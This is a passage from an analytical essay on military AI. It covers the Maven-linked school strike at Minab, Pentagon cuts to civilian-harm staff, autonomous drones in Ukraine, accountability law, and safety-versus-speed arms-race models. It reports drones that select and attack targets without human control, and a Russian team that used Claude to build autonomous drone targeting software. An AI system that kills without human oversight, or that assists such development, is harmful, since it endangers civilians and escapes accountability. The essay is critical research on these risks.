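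The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March. It put off a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a date.

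The public account therefore depends on anonymous sources, who may have reasons to blame either the software or their colleagues. Semafor's sources said that humans, not AI, were responsible. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is almost certainly right, since nobody has reported that Maven ordered or launched the attack. But that doesn't rule out a software failure, because a person also makes the final decision when a program puts a bad target on the list and nobody has time to question it.

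### The specialists the Pentagon cut

The Pentagon had started to build a better check after an earlier mistake. In August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The operators had followed his white car for hours and mistook the water containers he was loading for explosives. Like the crew of the Vincennes in 1988, they seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected.

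A year later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce civilian harm. It placed specialists at the military's regional headquarters, created a centre to collect lessons from past strikes, and aimed to counter the biases that lead people to misidentify targets. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the plan also called for closer analysis of risks before an attack, including real-time maps of where civilians were. A map of this kind for Minab would presumably have included a primary school.

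The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, when Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority. More than a dozen current and former national security personnel told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force, broadened the categories of people and things the military could target, and fired inspectors general. These changes affected all three forms of concern for civilians: the harm an army accepts, the checks it makes before a strike and the investigations it carries out afterwards.

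Current and former officials told Allam that the old policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Some of them may have been defending their own work, and the programme was too young to have much of a record. No comparable American war took place with the full programme running, so nobody can test its effect by comparison. Still, it is hard to see how dismissing people whose job was to look for civilians could help planners notice a school.

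Israel loosened its rules when it feared for its existence, as studies of past wars would predict. The United States cut its civilian-harm staff months before the war with Iran, when no ground troops were dying there and its survival was not in danger. Fear can't explain those cuts. They are better explained by Hegseth's view that such rules hold soldiers back, and by the government's expectation that it would face few consequences for removing them.

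The specialists also cost very little compared with a campaign that fires Tomahawks at roughly $2 million each. An army's willingness to pay for cheap precautions is a good test of its concern for civilians. By that test, the 2025 cuts are stronger evidence than the use of Maven that this concern has eroded.

The Pentagon still reports some civilian deaths because Congress requires it. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report to Congress that became public in August 2026, in which the Pentagon accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. The Pentagon was far more candid about Yemen than Africa Command was about Somalia, where it counted two civilian deaths. But acknowledging deaths a year later does not prevent them, and the work of prevention lost its staff.

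### How AI could protect civilians

Palantir, which has an interest in selling Maven, told Airwars and The Intercept that the system's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Researchers without that interest have made the same argument in more detail. In 2022 Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, studied how past strikes had harmed civilians and proposed software to prevent similar mistakes. One tool would warn operators if people walked into the target area after the operators had estimated casualties. Another would alert them if they had lost track of a vehicle and begun following a different one. A third would recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof.

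Their most relevant idea for Minab was to have software compare the images used for a casualty estimate with newer ones and flag any differences. Human analysts can do this too, but the work is slow and tedious, and Semafor reported that it was unclear whether anyone had requested a comparison for the school. Image-recognition software can find changes such as a new wall and a new entrance.

Such a tool could make checking much faster. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 targets on a list have changed from military to civilian use. The software correctly flags 9 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50. If each of these 59 sites takes two hours to examine, twelve analysts can finish in a day of about ten hours. Without the software, the same analysts would need almost 17 days to examine all 1,000 sites. These figures are invented, but they show how even an imperfect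 program might save many lives by narrowing down the sites that people need to check.

Maven could perhaps have done some of this already. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, argues in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* that such platforms can flag old data, call for extra verification and take in recent satellite images. If planners gave Maven an outdated record without using these functions, the institute considers the mistake a preventable failure in how they set up the system.

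Central Command apparently agrees that better checks were possible, since it tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes are sensible, but the law requires an attacker to take *feasible* precautions. If Central Command could introduce these checks within a few months during a war, it becomes harder to argue that they were not feasible before the war began. The later improvement doesn't prove negligence, since people often see a solution only after an accident.

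No public evidence yet shows whether the new checks work. They also depend on someone acting on a warning, and CNN's report suggests that commanders had bypassed some before. An enemy could try to exploit software that recognises schools or red crosses by painting school signs or red crosses on a barracks, which would tempt officers to ignore genuine ones.

An army could also use the time it saves to attack more targets. In the example, the software misses one of the 10 wrongly listed sites. If the army then attacks 10,000 targets with the same rate of errors, it will hit 10 civilian sites, as many as it would have hit with the original list and no software. Whether better checking saves lives therefore depends on how many more targets the army decides to attack.

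### Software, old data, haste or policy

If someone had corrected the old record, this mistake probably would not have happened, because Maven would have had no obvious reason to recommend the school. The record might also have been enough to cause the mistake on its own, because armies have bombed the wrong building in this way without AI.

The mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 began in much the same way. American planners were aiming at a Yugoslav arms agency, but their map showed the embassy at its previous address, and the databases meant to catch such errors had the same old location. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target but failed to stop the strike. The director of the CIA told Congress that it was the only target his agency had proposed in the campaign, so its staff were not working through a long list.

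This is good evidence against blaming Maven for the whole disaster. The main difference in 2026 was scale. The Decoder cites reports that the software suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. If one record in 500 is wrong in this way, a list of 100 sites has about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one such error, while a list of 1,000 has about an 86 per cent chance and would include two on average. A longer list also leaves less time to review each site unless the army adds reviewers, and the Pentagon had been cutting their number.

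Maven may also have made the old record more convincing. Several people involved in the Pentagon's review reportedly thought staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. A target at the top of a ranked list can look as though someone has already checked it, even if the program has only repeated what was in a database. How much this mattered at Minab is unknown, because Semafor's sources suggest that human reviewers with the same outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it.

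Haste is harder to excuse here than in a battle. The crew of the Vincennes had about seven minutes to identify an aircraft, whereas the school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States and Israel chose the day on which they started the war. If planners needed another week to compare satellite images, they could have struck the more certain targets first. They may have had a military reason to attack the naval base next door immediately, before its crews and equipment dispersed, but this would not have required hitting every building in the area with a missile.

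Fast software does not have to lead to hasty decisions either. If Maven cuts the work on a list from several hours to a few minutes, staff can use the time saved to check the sites. A commander decides whether they do that or move on to the next list.

On the available evidence, policy probably deserves more of the blame than the software. The danger came from old data, which large databases will always contain. The Pentagon knew this, so it had set rules about the age of its images and hired specialists to look for this sort of mistake. Its leaders removed much of that protection before they fought a war in which software could produce targets faster than ever. The Pentagon's findings could still change this judgement, for instance if they show that Maven hid a warning about the site or that the specialists would never have reviewed it.

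The bombing in Belgrade led to at least some accountability beyond the compensation. Within a year the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Almost eight months after the strike in Minab, the families of the dead had not received even a published account of how the school came to be on the list.

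## Drones that pick their own targets in Ukraine

Lavender and Maven only propose targets, so a person can still stop an attack if there is time to think about it. In Ukraine, both armies are testing small drones that nobody can stop after launch. They are doing this mainly because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so many attacks fail if a person has to steer the final approach.

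### Why jamming favours autonomy

Many attack drones in this war are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that carry explosives. A pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers it into the target. The video and commands travel by radio, and a jammer blocks them with noise on the same frequencies. Vehicles and trenches often have their own jammers, which work best at close range, so the pilot tends to lose the picture in the last few seconds, when aim matters most.

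By spring 2025 drones were causing roughly 70 to 80 per cent of battlefield casualties, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), so a force whose drones can't reach their targets loses much of its firepower. Software can help by tracking the target in the camera image and steering towards it without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the software cuts the number of drones needed per hit from almost seven to between one and two. The estimate is rough because jamming and pilots' skill vary widely along the front.

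Both armies also get around jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't affect the cable, and the pilot can see the target until impact. But the cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag or break. Each drone also still needs a pilot. According to Bondar, whom AI Frontiers cites, Ukraine wants machines to replace people in direct combat, partly to conserve its limited forces. So demand for autonomy would probably continue even if the jamming stopped.

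### Locking on and choosing a target

In the version now in wide use, a pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software locks on to it and finishes the attack. The American directive on autonomous weapons would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target. In the experimental version, the software searches for objects that resemble the kinds its developers trained it to find, and attacks one. People decide where to send the drone and what kinds of object it may hit, but nobody sees the particular target before the attack, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon system.

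Until recently, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. But it is a short step from there to drones that choose their own targets. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith points out that earlier systems could already navigate by themselves, keep going under jamming and complete the strike once a person had chosen the target. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting.

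Illia, a soldier in Ukraine's National Guard, praised automated guidance but told AI Frontiers he had seen it lock on to a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". Once the pilot loses the link to the drone, they can't call off the attack if a child runs into the road, although the law requires an attacker to cancel a strike that turns out to be unlawful.

Locking on could still reduce civilian harm overall, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot may crash into civilians. If 15 per cent of drones hit without the software, an army that wants 100 hits has to launch about 667 and loses 567. If 75 per cent hit with it, the army launches 133 and loses 33. If one stray drone in 200 kills a civilian (an invented figure), the strays kill about three people without the software and probably nobody with it. But if the software also chooses the targets, and just three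 of the 100 hits are on occupied civilian cars, that would cancel the benefit. The army may also still launch all 667 drones and get 500 hits instead of 100.

### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024, Ukraine sent ten autonomous quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, an eastern city that Russia had captured the year before. They were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The public learned of the test only when New Scientist reported it, on 10 June 2026 according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026).

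New Scientist's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now makes drones. He said the drones had no connection to anyone once they switched to what he called "Terminator Mode", and nobody could see their video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones later flew over the area to see what had happened and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

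The account depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. He sells drones and wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on autonomous targeting, so he has a reason to advertise what such drones can do. But he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, where it would have been strange to volunteer a false story about a lethal test.

The Bakhmut attack may not have been the first of its kind. In 2021, UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The experts did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. Bakhmut is the clearer case because someone who helped make the technology has described the deaths.

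Most civilians had fled the area, which made it a safer place to test such a weapon than an inhabited city. But several hundred people were still living in nearby Chasiv Yar that spring, and a drone that attacks everything it detects would have attacked any of them who wandered into its path. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the flight afterwards couldn't show what the two soldiers had been doing when they died. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted drones in this war by signalling to the camera and following the drone to Ukrainian lines, which is impossible if nobody is watching the video.

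In the test, ten drones killed two soldiers and hit a truck, a modest result. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic inferred that the test had shown that keeping people in control was more effective. That may explain why Ukraine did not repeat the test at the time, but a single test from 2024 is poor evidence about software in 2026.

Ukraine now bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the press event said the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban. It is unclear whether the ban applied in 2024. In spring 2025 Bondar said Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force, so the ban may be newer than the test or an internal military rule.

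### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a large city near the front in southern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the operators had sent the drone to the gas station, where it was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. It failed to get past a nearby building. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it crashed into a wall and its debris killed the three civilians.

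Ukrainian investigators think no person was controlling the drone. It was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried small commercial computers made by the American company Nvidia, and investigators could read the contents because they were unencrypted. The investigators found images of the terrain, which a drone could use to stay on course, and code that they say showed which kinds of object it would recognise and attack.

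The missing antenna and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody steered the drone, but they don't show that it chose a target, because a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot, as many missiles do. Only the code is direct evidence of whether the drone chose its target, and the public has only Ukrainian experts' description of it. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But the newspaper's article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, as Meduza notes.

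Although Ukraine has an interest in publicising a Russian atrocity and in stopping Western chips from reaching Russia, the pieces of evidence are consistent with each other, and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

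If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone hit a wall on its way to a propane tank and did not mistake the victims for soldiers. A pilot with a clear picture might have steered around the building, though one with a jammed link might have crashed into it too. The failed manoeuvre matters less than the human decisions to send a drone to a gas station in a city and to train it to find tanks of explosive gas. If the drone had worked, it would have put everyone nearby in danger. A gas station can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, but neither Meduza nor The Insider reports that this one did.

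### Russian developers and Ukrainian tests

Building this kind of software no longer takes a large weapons company. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, the American AI company Anthropic described a small Russian team that had used its model Claude to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous FPV drones. According to Anthropic, the drones' onboard model could select targets, including a category labelled "person", and order a detonation without human approval.

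The team trained its software on Ukrainian combat footage, divided the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian equipment on a list of things to spare. Anthropic does not mention a category for civilians. If there was none, the software couldn't apply the rule of distinction, because it could recognise a person but not determine whether that person was a fighter. Its planned area of operations included front-line cities.

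Anthropic thinks the developers were freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to them had been used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The developers claimed funding from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology programmes, but Anthropic could not verify this. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real hardware, but Anthropic reports no use in combat. Anthropic banned the accounts. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes the case similarly.

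Anthropic's statement is useful because the company could see the developers' work directly, whereas investigators in Zaporizhzhia had to start from wreckage. But the company has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, and it can report only what its users did with Claude. The same document describes hackers, apparently linked to the Russian state, who stole a complete software kit for a drone vision system while targeting Ukraine and its drone suppliers. If one side builds a safeguard into its software, the other side may therefore be able to remove it once it has a copy.

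Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in the summer of 2026 that its armed forces were also testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. Meduza reported in August that there were no known deaths from these attacks. Tom's Hardware describes Ukraine's ban as applying to the targeting of people, so the tests may comply if the drones attack only equipment. But people are often in or beside equipment, so a drone that attacks trucks will also kill drivers.

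According to Ukraine, Russia began its own tests in Zaporizhzhia in May. Testing there resembles the Pentagon's early use of Maven in Somalia, where mistakes had few consequences for the people who made them. Any victims of a failed test in Zaporizhzhia would be citizens of Russia's enemy. Ukraine has more reason to avoid killing residents of Crimea, because it regards them as its own citizens.

### Who answers for the dead

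No one has yet been tried for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and some lawyers think autonomy could make a conviction impossible. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". A conviction usually depends on what a person knew or intended, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if their drone kills someone unforeseeably while no one is watching.

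Jamming adds to the problem by cutting off the drone's video, so it may be impossible to find out what its camera showed. A court would then have to judge people only on what they did before launch, when they had given the software examples of a kind of target but had not seen the target itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants binding duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

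He argues partly against Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war. Schmitt holds that whoever launches an autonomous weapon remains responsible for what it does and for taking the precautions that the law requires. On this view, not being able to see the target doesn't excuse the operator, who chose to launch the weapon under those conditions. A commander who sends a drone over a busy road without knowing how often it confuses vans with military trucks has arguably broken the law before the drone finds a target.

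Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that some deaths will leave nobody to punish, but denies that this problem is unique to machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank can't be convicted of a war crime either, even if the mistake was grossly careless. Heller cares more about whether autonomous weapons make such mistakes more often than soldiers do. He thinks critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly and stays calm, when real soldiers are frightened, tired and biased. The crew of the Vincennes, who thought a climbing airliner was diving at them, illustrate his point well.

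Heller also thinks having many people involved can make it easier to find someone responsible. In his example, a drone mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills several officers. The commander who launched it may not have known it could do this, but if a programmer knew, a court could convict the programmer of aiding the crime. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim surprise when it does so again.

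This is a good answer to the claim that autonomy creates a legal vacuum, but it works less well for drones in Ukraine. Heller notes that autonomous weapons can leave digital records that help investigators. But an FPV drone usually destroys itself, and one without a link sends no data back. Ukrainian experts could read the code in Zaporizhzhia because some drones had failed to explode and the Russians had not encrypted the code, which they can easily do in future drones.

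If a soldier misreads a van, the error usually ends there, but a software fault that makes a drone misread vans is present in every copy of the program. Developers can correct all the copies at once if someone discovers the fault, but an army that never sees what its drones hit may not discover it. Nobody has published error rates that would let outsiders compare autonomous drones with pilots in this war, so Heller's expectation that machines will eventually follow the law better than soldiers remains a prediction.

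The Zaporizhzhia attack is a fairly weak example for Castellanos-Jankiewicz's argument. The operators did not know who would die, but an artillery crew that shells a building does not know that either. The operators knew they were sending a drone to a gas station. If they also knew the station had no military use, attacking it was a war crime whichever of its tanks the drone picked. His argument is stronger for a weapon like the one near Bakhmut, where the operators chose an area and let the software choose the targets inside it.

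States can also be responsible, not only individuals. Under Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, without proof of what a particular operator intended. But it is difficult to hold Russia to account. It has not handed over the commanders whom the International Criminal Court already wants for strikes with ordinary missiles. For the families in Zaporizhzhia, that is probably a bigger obstacle than the drone's autonomy.

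### More tolerance, or the price of beating jamming?

Russian forces were killing many civilians with drones well before they tested autonomous ones. UN human rights monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed by short-range drones from both sides between February 2022 and April 2025, most of them in territory that Ukraine controlled. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in and around the city of Kherson were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see the people they were attacking over a video link, so having a human in control did not protect those civilians.

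Russia's tolerance of civilian deaths therefore seems to be more a cause of its use of autonomous drones than a result of it, since an army that already accepts such deaths has little reason to wait until its software is reliable. If the Ukrainian investigators are right about the propane tanks, Russia also built that tolerance into the drone's training. An autonomous drone has no civilian casualty threshold unless someone gives it one. The list of things it may attack also largely determines how much risk to civilians is accepted, and people write that list long before anyone knows who will be near a target.

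Ukraine's government fears for the country's survival and is short of soldiers, and past wars suggest that both pressures should make it accept more civilian harm. Bondar said in 2025 that Ukraine "doesn't put ethical questions as the first priority" because it needs weapons that work. AI Frontiers also reported that Ukraine had changed its drone training so that soldiers treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Russian troops had made such targets more common by using civilian clothes and vehicles. The change in training applied to human pilots as well, so jamming can't be the whole explanation.

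But Ukraine also suffers more from its own mistakes than most states at war do. It fights mainly on its own territory, so the bystanders are usually its own citizens, and it depends on weapons from allies whose voters may object to reports of civilian deaths. In the terms of the deployment rule, its internalised cost per death is high, which may help explain why it kept a ban on autonomous targeting of people while it was losing drones to jamming. Even so, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, treats the balance between survival and ethics as an open question.

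Some of the soldiers AI Frontiers interviewed wanted firm limits on AI. Vasyl, who commanded a drone unit, thought AI should only guide munitions to coordinates people had already entered. Danilo, from another brigade, said that "a human must necessarily participate in all processes". They had as much reason as anyone to want drones that could beat jamming, so their views suggest that danger at the front does not always make soldiers willing to give up control.

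An army that wants only to beat jamming can also take precautions with little military disadvantage. It can use a cable where the range allows, let software finish an attack only after a person has picked the target, or restrict autonomous searches to places without civilians. The search location greatly affects the share of targets that are civilian. Suppose a drone's software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 10 per cent of civilian cars for them. On a front-line track with 20 military vehicles and 5 civilian cars, it would mark 18 military vehicles and, on average, 0.5 civilian cars, so about 3 per cent of its targets would be civilian. On a city road with 20 military vehicles and 500 civilian cars, it would mark 18 military vehicles and 50 civilian cars, so about 74 per cent of its targets would be civilian.

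Jamming might justify letting drones pick their own targets on a front-line track, but it is a poor reason to do so on a city road. If Ukraine relaxes its ban, the areas where it lets drones search will be better evidence of how much civilian harm it accepts than the decision to use autonomy.

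## How indifference to civilian harm changes an arms race

Russia and Ukraine each have a reason to field autonomous drones quickly, because the side that waits may lose ground. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how this kind of pressure leads competitors to neglect safety. They had in mind teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but wrote that the model could apply to other technology races in which being first is a large advantage. The model assumes that a disaster ruins everyone, including whoever caused it. But when an army's software fails, the people who die are often civilians in another country, and changing the assumption to reflect this makes the race much more dangerous.

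### How racers trade safety for speed

Each team in the model has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A weaker team can therefore win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

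Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which gives the follower s(1 − e) on average. Or the follower can cut its own safety to just under s − D and finish first, which gives it almost s − D. Overtaking is better if

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to D/e, or to 1 if D/e exceeds 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If D = 0.2 and e = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8 instead, the follower would get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 by giving up and almost 0.6 by overtaking. At 0.5, the follower gets 0.3 either way, so it has no reason to overtake.

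The race becomes more dangerous as the lead shrinks or enmity (e) grows. Doubling e to 0.8 halves the leader's safety to 0.25. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities and 67 per cent if everybody does. The risk is higher in the second case because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks. With five teams, the figures rise to 80 and 83 per cent.

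### When the disaster kills outsiders

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a disaster that spares the racers, so the following variation is only an illustration. Suppose a failure kills outsiders but does not undo the victory. Each side counts a share d of that harm as its own loss, whichever side caused it. Winning is then worth 1 − d(1 − s) and losing is worth 1 − e − d(1 − s), where s is the winner's safety.

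If the follower overtakes, it gains e, because it no longer loses the race. But it wins with safety s − D instead of s, which raises the chance of disaster by D and costs it dD. It therefore overtakes whenever

e > dD

D is less than 1 in any race the follower could win, so the follower always overtakes if e is greater than d. This condition no longer depends on the leader's safety, s, so being less careful doesn't make the leader secure until s falls to D. At that point the follower would need a safety below zero to get ahead. With the same numbers as before, the leader's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

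In the original model, the shared danger restrains the racers because a disaster would leave the winner with nothing. If safety has fallen to 0.5, that happens half the time, so overtaking is worth only half as much. At some point the follower would rather let a fairly careful rival win than take the lead in a race that will probably end in disaster. If the disaster kills only outsiders, the winner keeps the full prize either way, so falling safety deters the racers only to the extent that they care about the victims.

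Moderate concern for the victims doesn't change this. Even at d = 1, where each side minds the disaster as much as it values the prize, the follower loses only 0.2 by overtaking and gains 0.4. It would stop racing only if d were above 2, and then the leader could choose complete safety. The jump is sudden because the model's arithmetic is simple, and real states would probably respond more gradually. But the underlying reasoning is the familiar argument that if the other side is going to build the weapon anyway, holding back saves few civilians and may lose the war.

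A penalty that falls only on the side causing the disaster works better. Suppose that side loses p and its rival loses nothing, so the payoff is 1 − p(1 − s) for winning and 1 − e for losing. The follower now overtakes only if e > p(1 − s + D), and the leader can keep a safety level of 1 + D − e/p, as long as this is between D and 1.

| Who bears the disaster | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
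|---|---|---|
| Everyone, and it destroys the prize | 0.5 | 50% |
| Outsiders, with each side feeling a share d of up to 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Whoever caused it, with a penalty worth half the prize | 0.4 | 60% |
| Whoever caused it, with a penalty worth the whole prize | 0.8 | 20% |

All four rows use D = 0.2 and e = 0.4. The last two rows cover actors such as a company that can lose its licence over its own product, or soldiers who could not live with having killed a child themselves. The second row covers someone who only wants fewer children to die, whoever kills them, because that person can tell themselves that the rival would have killed those children anyway. So a state that feels responsible for its own conduct may be more careful in a race than one that cares equally about every victim.

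### Does shared danger really restrain?

Economists disagree about how much a shared disaster deters. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, modelled a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. In the model, both sides suffer equally if the AGI goes wrong, whoever built it. Tan found that each country then might as well try to be first, however large the catastrophe, because waiting doesn't protect it from its rival's mistakes. Making the side that deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage could stop the race in Tan's model, and so could making the winner share the prize.

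*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can race or slow down at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate, and its results are more hopeful. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. A higher risk of disaster therefore favours slowing down, although the firms can still end up racing even if safety research is very fast. The results probably differ from Tan's partly because these firms have profits to protect, whereas second place is worth almost nothing in Tan's race. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which both sides can agree to be careful if they decide before the race begins.

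Poison gas is a rough historical parallel. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas but did not use it on the battlefield against each other, partly because each expected the other to retaliate. Japan used it widely against China, which could do little in return. A November 2025 white paper on arms control from China's State Council Information Office counts 1,791 documented instances and more than 200,000 casualties. Britain and Germany also had other reasons for restraint, including doubts about how useful gas would be, and Japan's attacks were deliberate rather than accidental. But the contrast fits the idea that states are more careful with a weapon when the harm can come back to them.

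An experiment suggests that penalties may be less effective than the table implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe, which also paid more immediately. But the more often players chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

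Players often chose Unsafe, and did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60. The researchers had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent chose Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks than those ahead, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as ideas for another experiment. The game also had no bystanders, so it can't show how people race when someone else bears the harm. Still, the results give some reason to think that seeing a rival take risks affects people more than the size of a penalty does.

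### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants one. In a security dilemma, a state arms itself for protection, its neighbours can't be sure that it won't attack, and they arm themselves in response. All of them may be less safe as a result. The problem is worse when weapons favour the attacker. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that if governments believe AI favours the attacker, each will fear that waiting gives the other side the advantage, and so have a reason to strike first.

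AI is also unusually hard for a rival to check. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that today waits for an operator's approval might need only a software update to attack without it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that uncertainty about how much AI weapons will matter has already led several countries to invest heavily in them. Policymakers who fear investing too little may overestimate the weapons, and may even look for a conflict in which to test them. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and defences against drones after seeing how well drones worked in Ukraine.

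Secrecy can increase the danger, even though ignorance made the race safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, teams that know nothing assume an average rival, but a defence ministry that knows little about its rival may assume the worst. If the leader believes its lead is only 0.05 when it is really 0.2, its safety in the original game falls from 0.5 to 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125. American politicians made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union although the United States was ahead.

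### What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have written

The most direct official statement about trading safety for speed comes from the United States. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He also told his staff that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth did not define "alignment", which in AI research means how reliably a system does what its developers or users intend.

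The orders that followed put the sentence into practice. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that staff must remove, and told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. AI companies must be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release, and this will be a main criterion for buying models. Project leaders must report every month on how fast they deploy. One of their seven projects develops AI agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

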